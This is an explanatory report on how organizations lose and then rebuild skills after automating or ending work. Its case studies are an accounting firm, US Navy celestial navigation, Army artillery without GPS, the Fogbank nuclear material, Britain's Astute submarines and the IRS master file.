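Managers turned down the accountants' plea for automation because they thought the accountants should have the knowledge themselves. The accountants began with the old program, which they could still open offline to see the past records of long-standing clients. They copied its tax report into Excel, tried to work out how it had calculated each figure, and compared its old results with their new calculations. This was enough for some fairly simple cases, but AccComp bought more help from the vendor's consultants for the hardest ones.

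The accountants also studied tax law and the program's manual, asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the rules, and met to work through problems. They wrote instructions for different kinds of cases so that the next person would not have to start again. AccComp ran workshops on example cases and sent staff to Chamber of Commerce courses, and this time attendance was compulsory. One accountant found it "painstaking" to check tax figures in Excel, but said it made the process clearer.

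All this took a lot of working time. An accountant who had mainly done ordinary bookkeeping, with some fixed-asset work, now spent most of her time on fixed assets and disliked the change. The team leader described the period as "really excruciating times".

By mid-2017, about two years after the switch-off, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. Neither paper reports that they regained full competence or gives the cost of the effort. AccComp later tried to automate some of the repetitive steps in the new system, so it regained an understanding of the work more than it returned the work to its accountants. It also spread the knowledge around the team, and the team leader helped only when nobody else could solve a problem.

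The accounting manager was frustrated that the firm had dropped the program without an equivalent replacement, but he valued having staff who could tell whether a figure made sense. He also thought that profit margins in outsourced accounting were too thin for so much manual work. According to Rinta-Kahila, he still considers the software highly beneficial and thinks complacency caught his team off guard. His view is reasonable, since AccComp could have kept the program and had each accountant prepare a few clients' reports by hand every year. That would have taken far less effort than two years of relearning and exposed the problem much earlier.

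### Why the firm could recover

AccComp could recover mainly because other people had kept the knowledge it had lost. The vendor's consultants understood the tax rules and the program's calculations. Some companies still did fixed-asset accounting by hand, and the Chamber of Commerce offered courses. If every firm in the country had used the same program for a generation, AccComp might have struggled to find anyone outside the vendor to teach its staff.

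The old program also gave the accountants worked examples with correct answers. A company that rents an AI system over the internet may lose all access to it when the contract ends, and even saved answers might not show how the system reached them. AccComp's program followed fixed rules, so its calculations were easier to reconstruct.

Sue and the team leader had done the work before, which probably helped them relearn it faster, although the researchers did not compare their progress with Amy's. AccComp also had time, because consultants could correct a wrong tax report months later, while a pilot or surgeon often has to get it right the first time.

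The vendor was willing to help AccComp even though the firm had just dropped its product. AccComp had left to simplify its systems, and the two companies were still on good enough terms to work together. If the vendor had gone bankrupt, or if AccComp had dropped the software because it no longer trusted the vendor, the accountants would have had to find the missing entries themselves.

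## The US Navy's return to navigation by the stars

The US Navy also gave up a skill, celestial navigation, because reliable technology made it seem unnecessary. Celestial navigation means finding a ship's position from the sun, moon, planets and stars. In the 1990s, the satellites of the Global Positioning System (GPS) made it look obsolete. Unlike AccComp, the Navy began relearning the skill while the technology still worked.

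### How a sextant gives a position

At any moment, every star is directly above some point on the Earth. Kruse explains in *Celestial Navigation* that a person standing at that point would see the star straight overhead, 90 degrees above the horizon. The star looks one degree lower for every 60 nautical miles the person is from that point. A sextant is a handheld instrument that measures the angle between the star and the horizon.

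Suppose a navigator measures the star Vega at 42.5 degrees above the horizon. That is 47.5 degrees short of overhead, so the ship is somewhere on a circle with a radius of 2,850 nautical miles, centered on the point directly beneath Vega. A second star gives another circle. The circles cross in two places, usually so far apart that the navigator knows which one is the ship's position.

The navigator uses an almanac to look up the point on Earth directly beneath each star. These points move as the Earth turns, so the navigator also needs an accurate clock. A four-second clock error can put the position off by a nautical mile.

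GPS is accurate to within feet. A skilled celestial navigator can get within about 1.5 miles, a Naval Academy instructor said in Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015). Another instructor put the error at up to several miles in HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*. Navigators have to see the stars and the horizon at the same time, which normally limits star sights to dawn and dusk. Between sights they use dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, course and speed.

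### What the Navy dropped and restored

Accounts differ on when the Naval Academy, a college for future officers, stopped teaching celestial navigation. The Los Angeles Times gives 1998, while Arneson (2015), in *Charting a New Course*, the Navy's own account, gives 2006. The Academy probably dropped it in two stages. In the 1990s, a review board recommended cutting the subject because it "is seldom used in the fleet", according to the sailing magazine Ocean Navigator. The Academy then cut the required course and replaced calculation by hand with software, but Ocean Navigator's *Despite buzz. Navy will still teach stars* reported at the time that students would learn to use the sextant. The remaining instruction seems to have ended in 2006, when the Navy also stopped training the fleet in celestial navigation.

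| Group | Teaching stopped | Teaching resumed | What they were taught after the revival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship navigators and their assistants | 2006 | 2011 | 26 hours for officers at the Navy's school in Newport, including sextant practice |
| Naval Academy students | 2006 | 2015 | Three hours of theory in the third year |
| Officer trainees at other universities | 2000 | Trial courses at three units from about 2015 | An overview like the Academy's |
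| Quartermasters (enlisted navigation specialists) | 2006 | 2016 or 2017 | Advanced training planned, including the sextant |

The Navy's most senior officer ordered the revival of celestial navigation. An Academy instructor told the Los Angeles Times that the problem with relying on computers was that "there's no backup". Press reports emphasized cyberattacks, but electrical faults and satellite malfunctions can also disable electronic navigation, and Arneson notes that cyberattacks are not the most likely cause of failure.

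The Navy has since expanded the training. According to the Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*, the course for future ship navigators grew from five weeks in 2025 to seven. The commander of the Navy's surface forces has also ordered every ship to practice celestial navigation when crossing open ocean.

### Why the revival was easy

The Navy had lost very little of what it needed to teach celestial navigation again. The Naval Academy still had its sextants, although people had asked about acquiring them in 1998. The US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for commercial ships, had never stopped teaching the subject, and one of its instructors shared materials with the Naval Academy.

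The Navy also still employed people who knew the method. DVIDS's *Navigating by the Stars* describes senior quartermasters who had learned it through hands-on training. An experienced sailor taught the quartermasters aboard the USS Bonhomme Richard, according to Naval Today's *USS Bonhomme Richard sailors navigate by the stars*. Such people were still serving because the gap in formal training, about five years for navigators and about nine for Academy students, was short compared with a naval career. A much longer gap would have been riskier. A retired captain set up a foundation in the 1980s to preserve the skill. It once had more than 500 navigators but closed in 2002, and by 2015, its founder said, the old navigators had "all passed away".

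The methods of celestial navigation had also been in print for centuries, so nobody had to reinvent them. The Academy taught from a standard textbook, and the US government still publishes *The American Practical Navigator*, a manual dating from the early 1800s. Project Gutenberg offers Draper's *Lectures in Navigation*, an old training course that explains the manual in simpler language. According to the U.S. Navy, the head of the office that produces its almanac helped make an introductory training module.

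The method hardly changes, either. AccComp's accountants had to catch up on tax law, but the stars move predictably and astronomers had kept publishing their positions. A navigator also needs very little operational state, because a crew that loses GPS mid-ocean can start from the last position in the ship's log.

### How well sailors can do it

Three hours of theory are not enough to train a navigator. An Academy spokeswoman told Ocean Navigator that midshipmen (the Academy's students) "do not learn to use the sextant" in the course, and one midshipman told HeraldNet that a person could spend a whole year of classes learning to use one. Some students get more practice on summer training cruises. Arneson reports that nearly 600 a year gain a "practical understanding" of the benefits of celestial navigation and of a navigator's daily work, but this is the Academy's own description, not a test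 result.

Officers who take the navigator course learn the full method, but many do not keep it up. Since 2015, Navy rules have required every ship to complete a set of celestial observations and calculations each day. Walter O'Donnell, who supervises the course, asked more than 1,000 students whether they had ever completed a set, and fewer than half said yes. O'Donnell and Chlaupek (2025) report in *Ships must practice celestial navigation* that most students admitted dropping celestial work first when administrative duties piled up. The rule applies to ships, not individuals, so some students may have served on ships where somebody else did the work, but the result is still poor for people about to become navigators.

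A few crews have shown that they can cross an ocean using celestial navigation. In 2016, the destroyer USS Benfold sailed 1,341 miles from Japan to Guam without using GPS. In *CELNAV US Merchant Marine cadets help Navy knock rust off sextants*, the ship's captain, Harts, admits he was too rusty to teach the subject. Four visiting students from the Merchant Marine Academy worked with the ship's quartermasters instead. Their first night's position was within five nautical miles of the GPS reading, and the ship never strayed more than four miles from its planned track.

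The best-documented voyage is that of the USS Essex, an amphibious assault ship that sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to California in February 2022. The bridge crew used no electronic navigation and did all the calculations by hand. They were five nautical miles off track on the first day, then stayed within two for the rest of the voyage. At night they routinely went 12 hours without fixing the ship's position, and cloud twice extended the gap to more than 15 hours.

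O'Donnell came aboard to help the ship's navigator, Caroline Stanton (later Chlaupek). Both had to be on or near the bridge for about 18 hours a day, and the calculations alone took three or four hours. Software would have saved much of this time, but they could not use it in the exercise. Other sailors watched the ship's true position on GPS and had orders to step in if the ship strayed ten miles.

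The Essex crew had prepared for months, plotting their position by hand across two earlier stretches of the Pacific and checking the results against GPS. In the Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home*, O'Donnell said the voyage proved the Navy had at least one navigator who could do this, and bet that there were "a few more". O'Donnell and Chlaupek are more optimistic in their 2025 article, writing that most navigators and senior quartermasters have the training for a similar voyage. Both statements may be true, since few of the many people with the training practice. The destroyer USS Porter also planned ahead for a similar Atlantic crossing in 2023. These voyages show that a prepared crew can do without GPS, but they don't show how an average crew would cope if GPS failed without warning.

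### Artillery crews without GPS

The Army has better evidence on unprepared units, because it jams their GPS during exercises. To fire a howitzer accurately, soldiers need to know where the gun is, which way it points, and what direction and elevation the shot requires. A computer system normally calculates the direction and elevation. The manual method, which soldiers call "charts and darts", uses plotting pins, protractors and printed firing tables.

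The Army's artillery school began teaching less of the manual method around 2009, after improvements to the computer system. *Field artillery back to emphasizing 'charts and darts'* (Sheftick, 2019) reports that the school reversed this change in about 2018, after electronic warfare had shut down systems in Crimea and Ukraine. New soldiers now learn the manual method before they use the computer.

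Major Robert Blackman coached units at the Joint Readiness Training Center, where brigades rehearse for war against a mock enemy. Blackman's 2020 thesis, *Do the U.S. Field Artillery’s Current Doctrine, Training, and Leadership/Education Domains Allow*..., estimates how the units that came in the 2019 fiscal year performed without their digital systems:

- About 20% could switch to manual methods and keep firing.
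- About 30% had brought the equipment but could not use it well without a coach's help.
- About 50% lacked both the skill and the necessary equipment. Some had left the equipment at home because they did not expect to need it or were not comfortable using it.

When someone interfered with their GPS, units also noticed only about 31% of the time and reported it to headquarters about 7% of the time. One battery waited about 30 minutes to set up its guns while it tried to fix their GPS, though it could have set them up by hand. Other batteries would not fire howitzers with faulty digital equipment, so they often used four or five guns instead of six.

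The performance figures are one officer's estimates, and Blackman does not say how many units they cover. The school had only just restored manual training, so most of the soldiers would not yet have benefited from it. The figures are still a useful warning, because all these units had trained artillery crews, yet many had no usable fallback.

### Map and compass

The Army made a similar mistake with land navigation, or finding a route on foot with a map and compass. In 2018, it removed the subject from its course for new sergeants to make room for classroom teaching. Smith (2024), in *Return to Land Navigation Training*, explains that the Army expected soldiers' own units to teach it, but the units' training schedules made this difficult. The Army restored the subject in 2024, but first had to train and certify the course's instructors to teach it.

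Active-duty soldiers are supposed to practice land navigation every year, but instructors at Fort Bliss, Texas, found that some students could not plot a point on a map and others had forgotten how, according to *Traditional Land Navigation Returns to the Basic Leader Course* (Trujillo, 2024). After lessons and a field exercise, the class had a 98% success rate, but the students worked in teams, so a weak navigator could have passed by following a good one.

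### How often GPS fails

Jamming drowns out GPS signals with radio noise, and spoofing replaces them with false signals that make a receiver show the wrong position. Both have become common near conflicts. Fighting between Iran and the United States began on February 28, 2026, according to the *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) from UKMTO, a British office that monitors threats to shipping. In September, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026) described interference in the Gulf as "recurring". In November, jamming was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day around the Strait of Hormuz, and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional methods, according to Harding's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026).

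GPS interference can also happen far from a war. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, describe an incident on January 29, 2026, involving seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach.

These reports support traditional navigation in general more strongly than they support the sextant. Ships near a coast can find their position from landmarks and radar, which are usually more useful than a star sight with an error of a mile or two. Stanton said that crews need the stars when they are on the open ocean with no land in sight. A jammer on shore is less likely to reach them there, but an attack on the satellites or a failure of the ship's own equipment would still affect them.

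### Better electronics as a backup

A navy could instead back up GPS with other machines. An inertial system measures a vehicle's movements and adds them up from a known starting point. It needs no outside signal, though small errors build up over time. Nesaw (2025), in *Next-gen navigation systems reach Army units*, reports that the Army was equipping vehicles with a navigation system designed for places where GPS is unreliable. Cazalet (2026), in *Navigation via space junk, magnetic fields, and gravity*, reports on new Honeywell technology that uses all three as references. The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* argues for navigating by signals from communications satellites and cell towers.

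Machines can even replace the sextant. The French company Sodern is adapting an automatic star tracker for ships, which it says will find a position to within a few hundred meters by day or night. Daily Euronaval's *Astradia* (2026) reports that sea trials will start in 2027 and production could begin in 2028. If the tracker works as promised, it will be several times more accurate than a skilled person with a sextant, and nobody will have to spend 18 hours a day near the bridge.

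Blackman replies that new military equipment can take decades to develop and that adversaries will find ways to counter it. This is a good reason not to wait for the next system, but a weaker argument against inertial systems, which already exist and have no incoming signal to jam. A better argument for human skill is that it can still work when a failure, such as a loss of power, disables all the electronics at once. Adding more machines leaves navigation delegated to machines, which may share weaknesses. But for most GPS failures, a good electronic backup would probably be more useful than a sextant, especially with a crew that seldom practices.

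The services also argue that manual training makes people better at using the machines. O'Donnell says that navigators who learn on paper first can look at a screen and realize that something "doesn't look right". An artillery instructor told Sheftick that soldiers who do not understand the chart will not understand what the computer is doing for them. Noticing such errors would be especially valuable during spoofing, when the equipment appears to work normally. The evidence so far is mostly instructors' impressions, but the Army could test the claim at its training center by checking whether units that are good at manual gunnery notice GPS interference more often than other units.

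## Fogbank, a nuclear weapon material that had to be reinvented

The US Navy could relearn celestial navigation from textbooks because the method had been in print for centuries. The US government had no such textbook when it tried to resume making Fogbank, a material in some of its nuclear warheads, and even the people who used to make it had not fully understood how the process worked.

Fogbank is the code name of a material whose composition and purpose are secret. The government had stopped making it rather than automating its production, so the case shows how fallback capacity disappears but not how automation causes that. Much of the public information comes from *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an unclassified summary of an investigation by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress.

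### Closing the plant and starting again

The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank from 1975 to 1989, partly for the W76, a warhead carried on submarine missiles. In the early 1990s, when the government had no plan to refurbish the W76, it decided to end production and dismantle the facility. By 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, planned to refurbish the warhead and needed new Fogbank.

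According to GAO, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left. The only production facility still standing was a small pilot plant that had made test batches.

NNSA recognized Fogbank as one of the program's highest risks and made a sensible plan. The agency would build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop an alternative material that was easier to make. It carried out all three parts of the plan late or incompletely.

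| Step | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments in the pilot plant | Throughout construction of the new plant | Stopped in 2003 for lack of money, resumed in 2004 |
| New plant opens | March 2005 | About a year late |
| Alternative material | Considered in 2000 | Dropped, then taken up in 2007 |
| First refurbished warhead | September 2007 | September 2008 |

The new plant was the first manufacturing facility built at Y-12 in 30 years, so the site also lacked recent experience in opening plants. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments, and it disagreed with NNSA about which safety rules applied. NNSA had dropped the alternative material partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In its own review of an earlier warhead program, NNSA had warned against reasoning that "we did it before so we can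 do it again".

In March 2007, NNSA discovered problems with the final batches of new Fogbank. It declared a "Code Blue", which made the material a priority across its laboratories and plants, but still missed the September deadline. It succeeded in the spring of 2008.

The overrun came to $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million on fixing production, $23 million on the alternative material and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant ready during the delay. Some accounts count the $23 million twice and give a total of $92 million. The overrun was about 2% of the $3.1 billion that NNSA then expected the W76 program to cost. It excludes the planned cost of the new plant, so it understates the cost of restoring production.

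GAO blamed poor risk management and noted that the plant's one-year delay matched the program's delay almost exactly. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, concluded that the case showed mismanagement rather than a lack of expertise. But better management would only have preserved the two years NNSA had set aside for relearning. NNSA needed those years, and a new plant, because it had lost its old capacity to make Fogbank.

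NNSA was luckier with the B61 bomb, which needed a plastic it no longer made. It spent $11 million trying to develop a substitute and failed. After the military dropped an outdated requirement, NNSA could go back to the original plastic. It got enough by taking apart retired bombs, which works only while the old parts last.

### An ingredient nobody knew about

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the nuclear components of the W76, explained the Fogbank failures in a 2009 article, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. The new production team had run into problems similar to those the original scientists had noted. Investigators traced them to an impurity. The original purification process had left some of it in the material, subtly changing its structure, and a later production step depended on that change. The original makers had never documented, tested or controlled this effect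 because they did not know it mattered.

The new plant's purification removed too much of the impurity. Microsoft (2016), in an article on reviving old software, explains that the plant used modern cleaning processes that did not exist when Y-12 first made Fogbank. Once the team understood the problem, it worked out how much of the impurity the process needed, added it in a separate step and monitored the amount.

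NNSA therefore ended up understanding the process better than the original makers had. It describes the new Fogbank as "as good as, if not better than, the original product". That is the agency's own judgment, and it cannot check the new material with underground nuclear tests, as was done with the original, because the United States stopped them in 1992.

### Why better records would not have been enough

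NNSA denies that it ever lost the recipe. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it says only that the departure of experienced staff "further complicated" the work of building a new plant. This is hard to reconcile with GAO's finding that NNSA had lost knowledge of how to make the material, especially since NNSA had told GAO that it generally agreed with the report. But if NNSA still had the recipe, records were even less useful than GAO's account suggests, because people who had the recipe still made bad Fogbank.

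Complete records of the steps, suppliers and equipment would have saved some trial and error, and long interviews with retiring staff might have captured some of their unwritten know-how. Neither would have explained the impurity's role, because the staff did not know about it. They made good Fogbank because their purification process happened to leave enough of the impurity in.

A plant that keeps running preserves such accidents without anyone having to understand them. An exact copy might have done the same, but a plant built 15 years later is rarely exact. Suppliers change, safety rules tighten, and engineers install better equipment, and any of these changes can remove something the process needed. To rebuild a lost process, an organization therefore needs samples of the old product, measurements from old batches, and enough time to find out why its first attempts fail.

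Office work can also depend on effects that nobody has noticed. Suppose the clerks in a benefits office phone applicants to confirm their addresses, and the calls also reveal that many people have misunderstood the form. If nobody notices this, the manual will describe the calls only as address checks, and an AI system that confirms addresses from a database will replace them. If the office later takes the work back, clerks who follow the manual perfectly may still use the database instead of phoning, and nobody will know why there are more mistakes than before.

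### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

More than a decade before the Fogbank failures, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the ability to make nuclear weapons could be lost, because designing and building them takes tacit knowledge. This challenged the common view that the bomb can't be uninvented because the physics will always be in textbooks. If design work stopped and the designers had no successors to teach, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented, and a country that wanted them back would have to do something closer to reinventing them than to copying them. Some knowledge could be lost even without disarmament, for instance under a ban on nuclear tests.

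During the Second World War, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* reports that the first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, partly because it had taken on some extra tasks, but also because practical problems that had looked simple turned out not to be.

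Copying the atomic bomb was also slow. In June 1945, the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. Even with Stalin's full support, Soviet scientists took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans took to build the original. Britain also took longer than the United States, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, attribute these delays partly to skills that each country had to develop for itself.

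The rest of the evidence comes from interviews with weapons designers at Los Alamos and a second American laboratory, Livermore. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines but insisted that the programs did not replace human judgment. One said that the programs accounted for 95% of the physical phenomena at best and sometimes only half. The designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured result came within 25% of it. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and their number was falling fast.

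### Objections to the uninvention thesis

The historical evidence does not separate the effect of tacit knowledge from other factors. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, and that could account for much of the four years. The British case fits the thesis less well, because Britain had people with first-hand experience and was slow anyway. MacKenzie offers a possible explanation. A large organization built the first bombs, and each member worked on a narrow part, so a few returning scientists could not have brought all of its knowledge home. But postwar Britain was also short of money. The designers also had an interest in telling interviewers that computers could not replace them.

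Countries that started later have sometimes moved faster than the pioneers. The United States took more than seven years to get from its first atomic test, in 1945, to its first full-scale hydrogen bomb test, in 1952. China took less than three years, from 1964 to 1967, although France took more than eight. Latecomers benefit from knowing that the weapon can be built. Mackenzie and Spinardi also concede that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly.

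Even complete reinvention might not take long. The Americans built the first bomb in under four years, without knowing when they started that it would work. Uninvention would therefore delay a determined government by some years rather than stop it. The delay could still be useful under a disarmament treaty, because it would give other countries time to notice the new program. US intelligence followed even South Africa's small, secret program in reasonable detail.

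Fogbank fits the qualified version of the thesis well. NNSA had to partly reinvent the material, and it succeeded. Nukewatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, from a group that campaigns for disarmament, concludes from the Los Alamos article that NNSA needed only to give "some emphasis" to restarting production. That understates the difficulty, since the work took eight years, a new plant and an emergency program. NNSA also had working laboratories, a pilot plant and old warheads that still contained the original material, which is far more than a country that had dismantled its whole weapons program would have to start from.

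Better computing can replace some experience. In 2000, Los Alamos could not show by simulation that the alternative material would behave exactly like Fogbank, and the Navy preferred Fogbank because it had been through real nuclear tests. GAO reported that by 2007 the simulations had improved enough that the laboratory planned to certify the alternative.

Documentation has improved too. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes an AI tool that lets researchers search more than two million classified documents collected over eight decades. Staff calculated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalog them all. Detailed production records from a closed plant in Colorado already help the laboratory with current work. But the same issue of its magazine stresses mentoring and the deliberate transfer of tacit knowledge, so the laboratory evidently doesn't expect the archive to be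 enough. A search tool can find only what somebody wrote down. A more capable AI system might work out a missing step, for example by comparing old batches with new ones, but this would be little help to people trying to do without AI.

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament last, along with removing the materials and institutions behind the weapons and changing how people see the weapons. This is more convincing than relying on lost knowledge alone, since a government that kept its factories and still wanted weapons could pay people to relearn how to make them.

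Some advocates of disarmament propose that countries without nuclear weapons could still deter one another through their ability to rebuild them. Ford, in a paper quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the genie of nuclear knowledge ever be put back*, warns that what a country could once do can be "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence". The same warning applies to a government that counts on being able to take authority back from AI.

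### Britain's Astute submarines

Britain lost much of its ability to design nuclear submarines while it was still building them. In 1997, the Ministry of Defence ordered the first three submarines of the Astute class. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness was still finishing the last of the previous class, the Vanguards, but most of their design work had ended years earlier. The yard's workforce had fallen from about 13,000 to about 3,000, and many experienced designers had gone. Those who remained also had to learn new 3D design software.

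By 2003, the program was in such trouble that the ministry agreed to add about £430 million. The yard's owner, BAE Systems, brought in the American submarine builder Electric Boat, whose designers had kept working on new submarines. They helped complete the design and taught the British staff to use the design software. In 2009, the first submarine was 57 months late, and the forecast cost of the first three had risen by £1.35 billion, or 53%. HMS Astute entered service in 2010.

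Lost skill was one of several causes. The original price and schedule were too optimistic. The ministry had also given the contractor more responsibility while cutting its own expert staff, so it was slow to see how badly the work was going. The figures are therefore an upper limit on the cost of losing design capacity, and the true amount is probably much lower.

Britain could get help because a close ally had kept designing submarines and was willing to share what it knew. NNSA drew on other laboratories and private companies, but it had no second Fogbank plant to learn from.

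## The US tax agency's master file, in use since the 1960s

The US government had trouble making Fogbank again because it had closed the old plant. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, has had similar trouble reproducing a computer system that never stopped running. Its Individual Master File is a *legacy system*, an old system that an organization still depends on and finds hard to change, understand or retire.

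The IRS wants to replace the master file with newer software, which should be easier than returning the work to human clerks. But the agency still needs people who know what the old system does, because they have to make the new one do the same.

### What the master file does

The master file holds individual taxpayers' accounts, including their returns, payments and adjustments. John Koskinen, a former IRS commissioner, calls it the "heart of the tax season" in Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024).

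The master file consists of a series of programs, called runs, that process transactions in batches. When a return or payment arrives, the early runs check and prepare it. The core runs, 12 and 15, then add the transaction to the taxpayer's account, calculate the balance and determine whether anything else should happen, such as a refund or a notice. Later runs finalize the account. According to the Treasury Department's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan*, more than 60,000 employees use a connected system every day to look up accounts and send updates to the master file.

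The original programmers wrote much of the master file in assembly language, which is one step above the strings of zeros and ones that a computer executes. It contains few recognizable words and works only on a particular type of machine. Other parts are in COBOL, an old business language. TIGTA's *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Making Progress* (2020) reports that some of the assembly programs have been in operation since 1963 and that the whole system has about 961,000 lines of code. (TIGTA is the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration.)

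Tax law is written in statutes, but a computer needs exact instructions for every case, including many that the statutes leave open. IRS programmers have been settling these details in code for 60 years. TIGTA found that a new assembly programmer can take years to understand the logic of the core runs. The IRS also has teams that extract rules from the old code, which it would not need to do if it had a complete written version of them.

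The lack of a complete manual would also be the main obstacle to doing the work by hand. IRS computers handle about 163 million taxpayers. If a clerk could deal with each account in half an hour a year, the job would take about 45,000 full-time clerks, and a government could hire that many people.

### Half a century of attempts to replace it

TIGTA's *Inflation Reduction Act* (2025) describes a series of modernization programs going back to 1970.

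| Program | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tax Administration System, 1970 and 1980 | New tax computer systems | Halted, partly over privacy and data security |
| Tax Systems Modernization, 1986–1996 | 15 years, $8–10 billion | Over $3 billion spent, with minimal improvement |
| Business Systems Modernization, from 1998 | 15 years, about $8 billion for contractors | About $3.7 billion spent by 2009 |
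| Customer Account Data Engine (CADE), the main part of that program | Replace the master file, starting in 2001, for $66 million | Abandoned in 2009 |
| CADE 2, from 2009 | Full deployment by fiscal year 2028 | Partly in use |

The $3.7 billion covers the whole modernization program, so it isn't directly comparable with the $66 million estimate for CADE.

CADE 2 has gone further by converting the master file in pieces. In 2016, the IRS set up a project to rewrite Runs 12 and 15 in Java, a modern language many programmers know. The team expected to finish development in August 2021, then in September 2022, then in April 2023, according to TIGTA's *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project's Estimation Methodology Aligns with Best Practices* (2022). Some of the delay came from underestimating the work, and some from government shutdowns and new laws. The 2017 tax act delayed the project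 by five months because it changed the code the team was trying to copy.

The IRS planned to switch to the new code in January 2025 and estimated that a six-month delay could cost up to $70 million. Government Executive (2024) reported that the agency decided to wait until after that year's tax season anyway. The Java versions of both runs have been in regular use since mid-2025. According to the Treasury Department's plan, the IRS also converted several of the earlier runs in fiscal year 2025. It still has to finish converting the earlier runs and start on the ones that finalize accounts.

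The completion date is doubtful. In March 2025, the Treasury paused IRS modernization to rethink its strategy, and TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) found that the shutdown that autumn delayed key projects again. Congress provided $79.4 billion for the IRS in 2022, partly for new technology, but has since taken back more than half. The rest will run out in fiscal year 2028, according to Government Executive (2026). The National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* gives 2030 as the expected end of CADE 2. In the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS IT overhaul set to finish by 2028, former official says*, former acting commissioner Michael Faulkender still expects the IRS to finish its overhaul by 2028, but admits that the agency was "five years away" for 35 years.

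### Why a working program is so hard to replace

Congress often changes tax law, and IRS programmers have to add the changes to the code before the next filing season. Given that deadline, they are likely to update the program first and the documentation later, if at all. The people who remember why a rule is there eventually leave. According to the Treasury Department's plan, new IRS staff increasingly don't know the old languages and data structures, and the employees who do are eligible to retire.

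Other systems come to rely on the master file's output and may depend on details that its programmers never meant to guarantee, such as the order of records or a blank field. A programmer would have to know about every program that uses one of those details to change it safely.

After enough years, nobody can say with confidence what a change to an old program would break, and the program's behavior becomes its only complete specification. The IRS therefore required its new code to produce the same output as the old. Engineers ran both versions on large numbers of transactions and compared the results. According to TIGTA's *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), they sorted the mismatches into errors in the new code, problems in the old code or data, and acceptable differences.

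This method finds only the differences that the test cases trigger. The IRS originally wanted 38 defect-free processing cycles before running the two versions side by side. When it was clear the team would miss this target, managers let the parallel runs begin while engineers were still fixing defects. The plan left out the peak filing season and did not fully test the year-end cycles before the January switch. Postponing the switch until after the 2025 season was therefore sensible, even at a cost of tens of millions of dollars.

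The IRS also had to be ready to return to the old code if the new code failed. It had to maintain both versions and keep people who understood the old one, so the conversion temporarily increased demand for the scarcest staff.

### A rule that appears only in the code

Suppose the manual tells staff to charge taxpayers a penalty of 0.5% of their unpaid tax for each month they are late, and programmers write a new system from it. For a taxpayer who is one month late in paying $900, the new system charges $4.50, while the old system charges nothing.

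A programmer finds an instruction in the assembly code, added decades ago, that skips any penalty below $5. The manual doesn't mention it. Perhaps managers decided that such small bills weren't worth the postage, or perhaps a programmer added the limit as a temporary fix. The new code follows the manual, but if it were launched, many people would get small bills for the first time.

The team can copy the rule, remove it, or ask Congress or the IRS's lawyers what the law requires. To choose well, they need to know why the rule exists, which the code may not show. They might also miss the rule. If every test case were one month late and owed at least $1,000, every penalty would be $5 or more, and the two systems would agree in every test.

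This example is invented, but it shows why translating a program is easier than understanding it. A translator can copy the $5 limit without anyone noticing it, and the limit will surprise the programmers again the next time Congress changes the penalty. The Fogbank team had a similar problem with the impurity, but they had lost the process that produced it. The IRS can still run the old program and see what it does.

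The cost of reprogramming old code can also affect which tax laws are practical and how soon they take effect, even though Congress has full legal authority over taxes. In a reference document from the CADE years, the IRS acknowledged that the master file could not easily or cheaply handle some complex changes in tax law.

### Other old federal systems

Other federal agencies also rely on old systems. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) identified the 11 federal legacy systems most in need of modernization. They were between 23 and 60 years old and cost about $754 million a year to run. Eight used outdated languages, and only three had complete modernization plans. GAO withheld the systems' names, but the National Taxpayers Union matched the two Treasury systems to the IRS's master file for businesses and the system that employees use to look up accounts. The Individual Master File was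 probably on GAO's 2019 list of the ten most critical systems instead.

By February 2025, agencies had finished modernizing three of those ten systems. The Small Business Administration completed its project in April 2023, when its system was about 21 years old. It acted much earlier in its system's life than the IRS did, when some of the people who built the system could still have been working. The Defense Department's system was even younger, at 14 years old in 2019.

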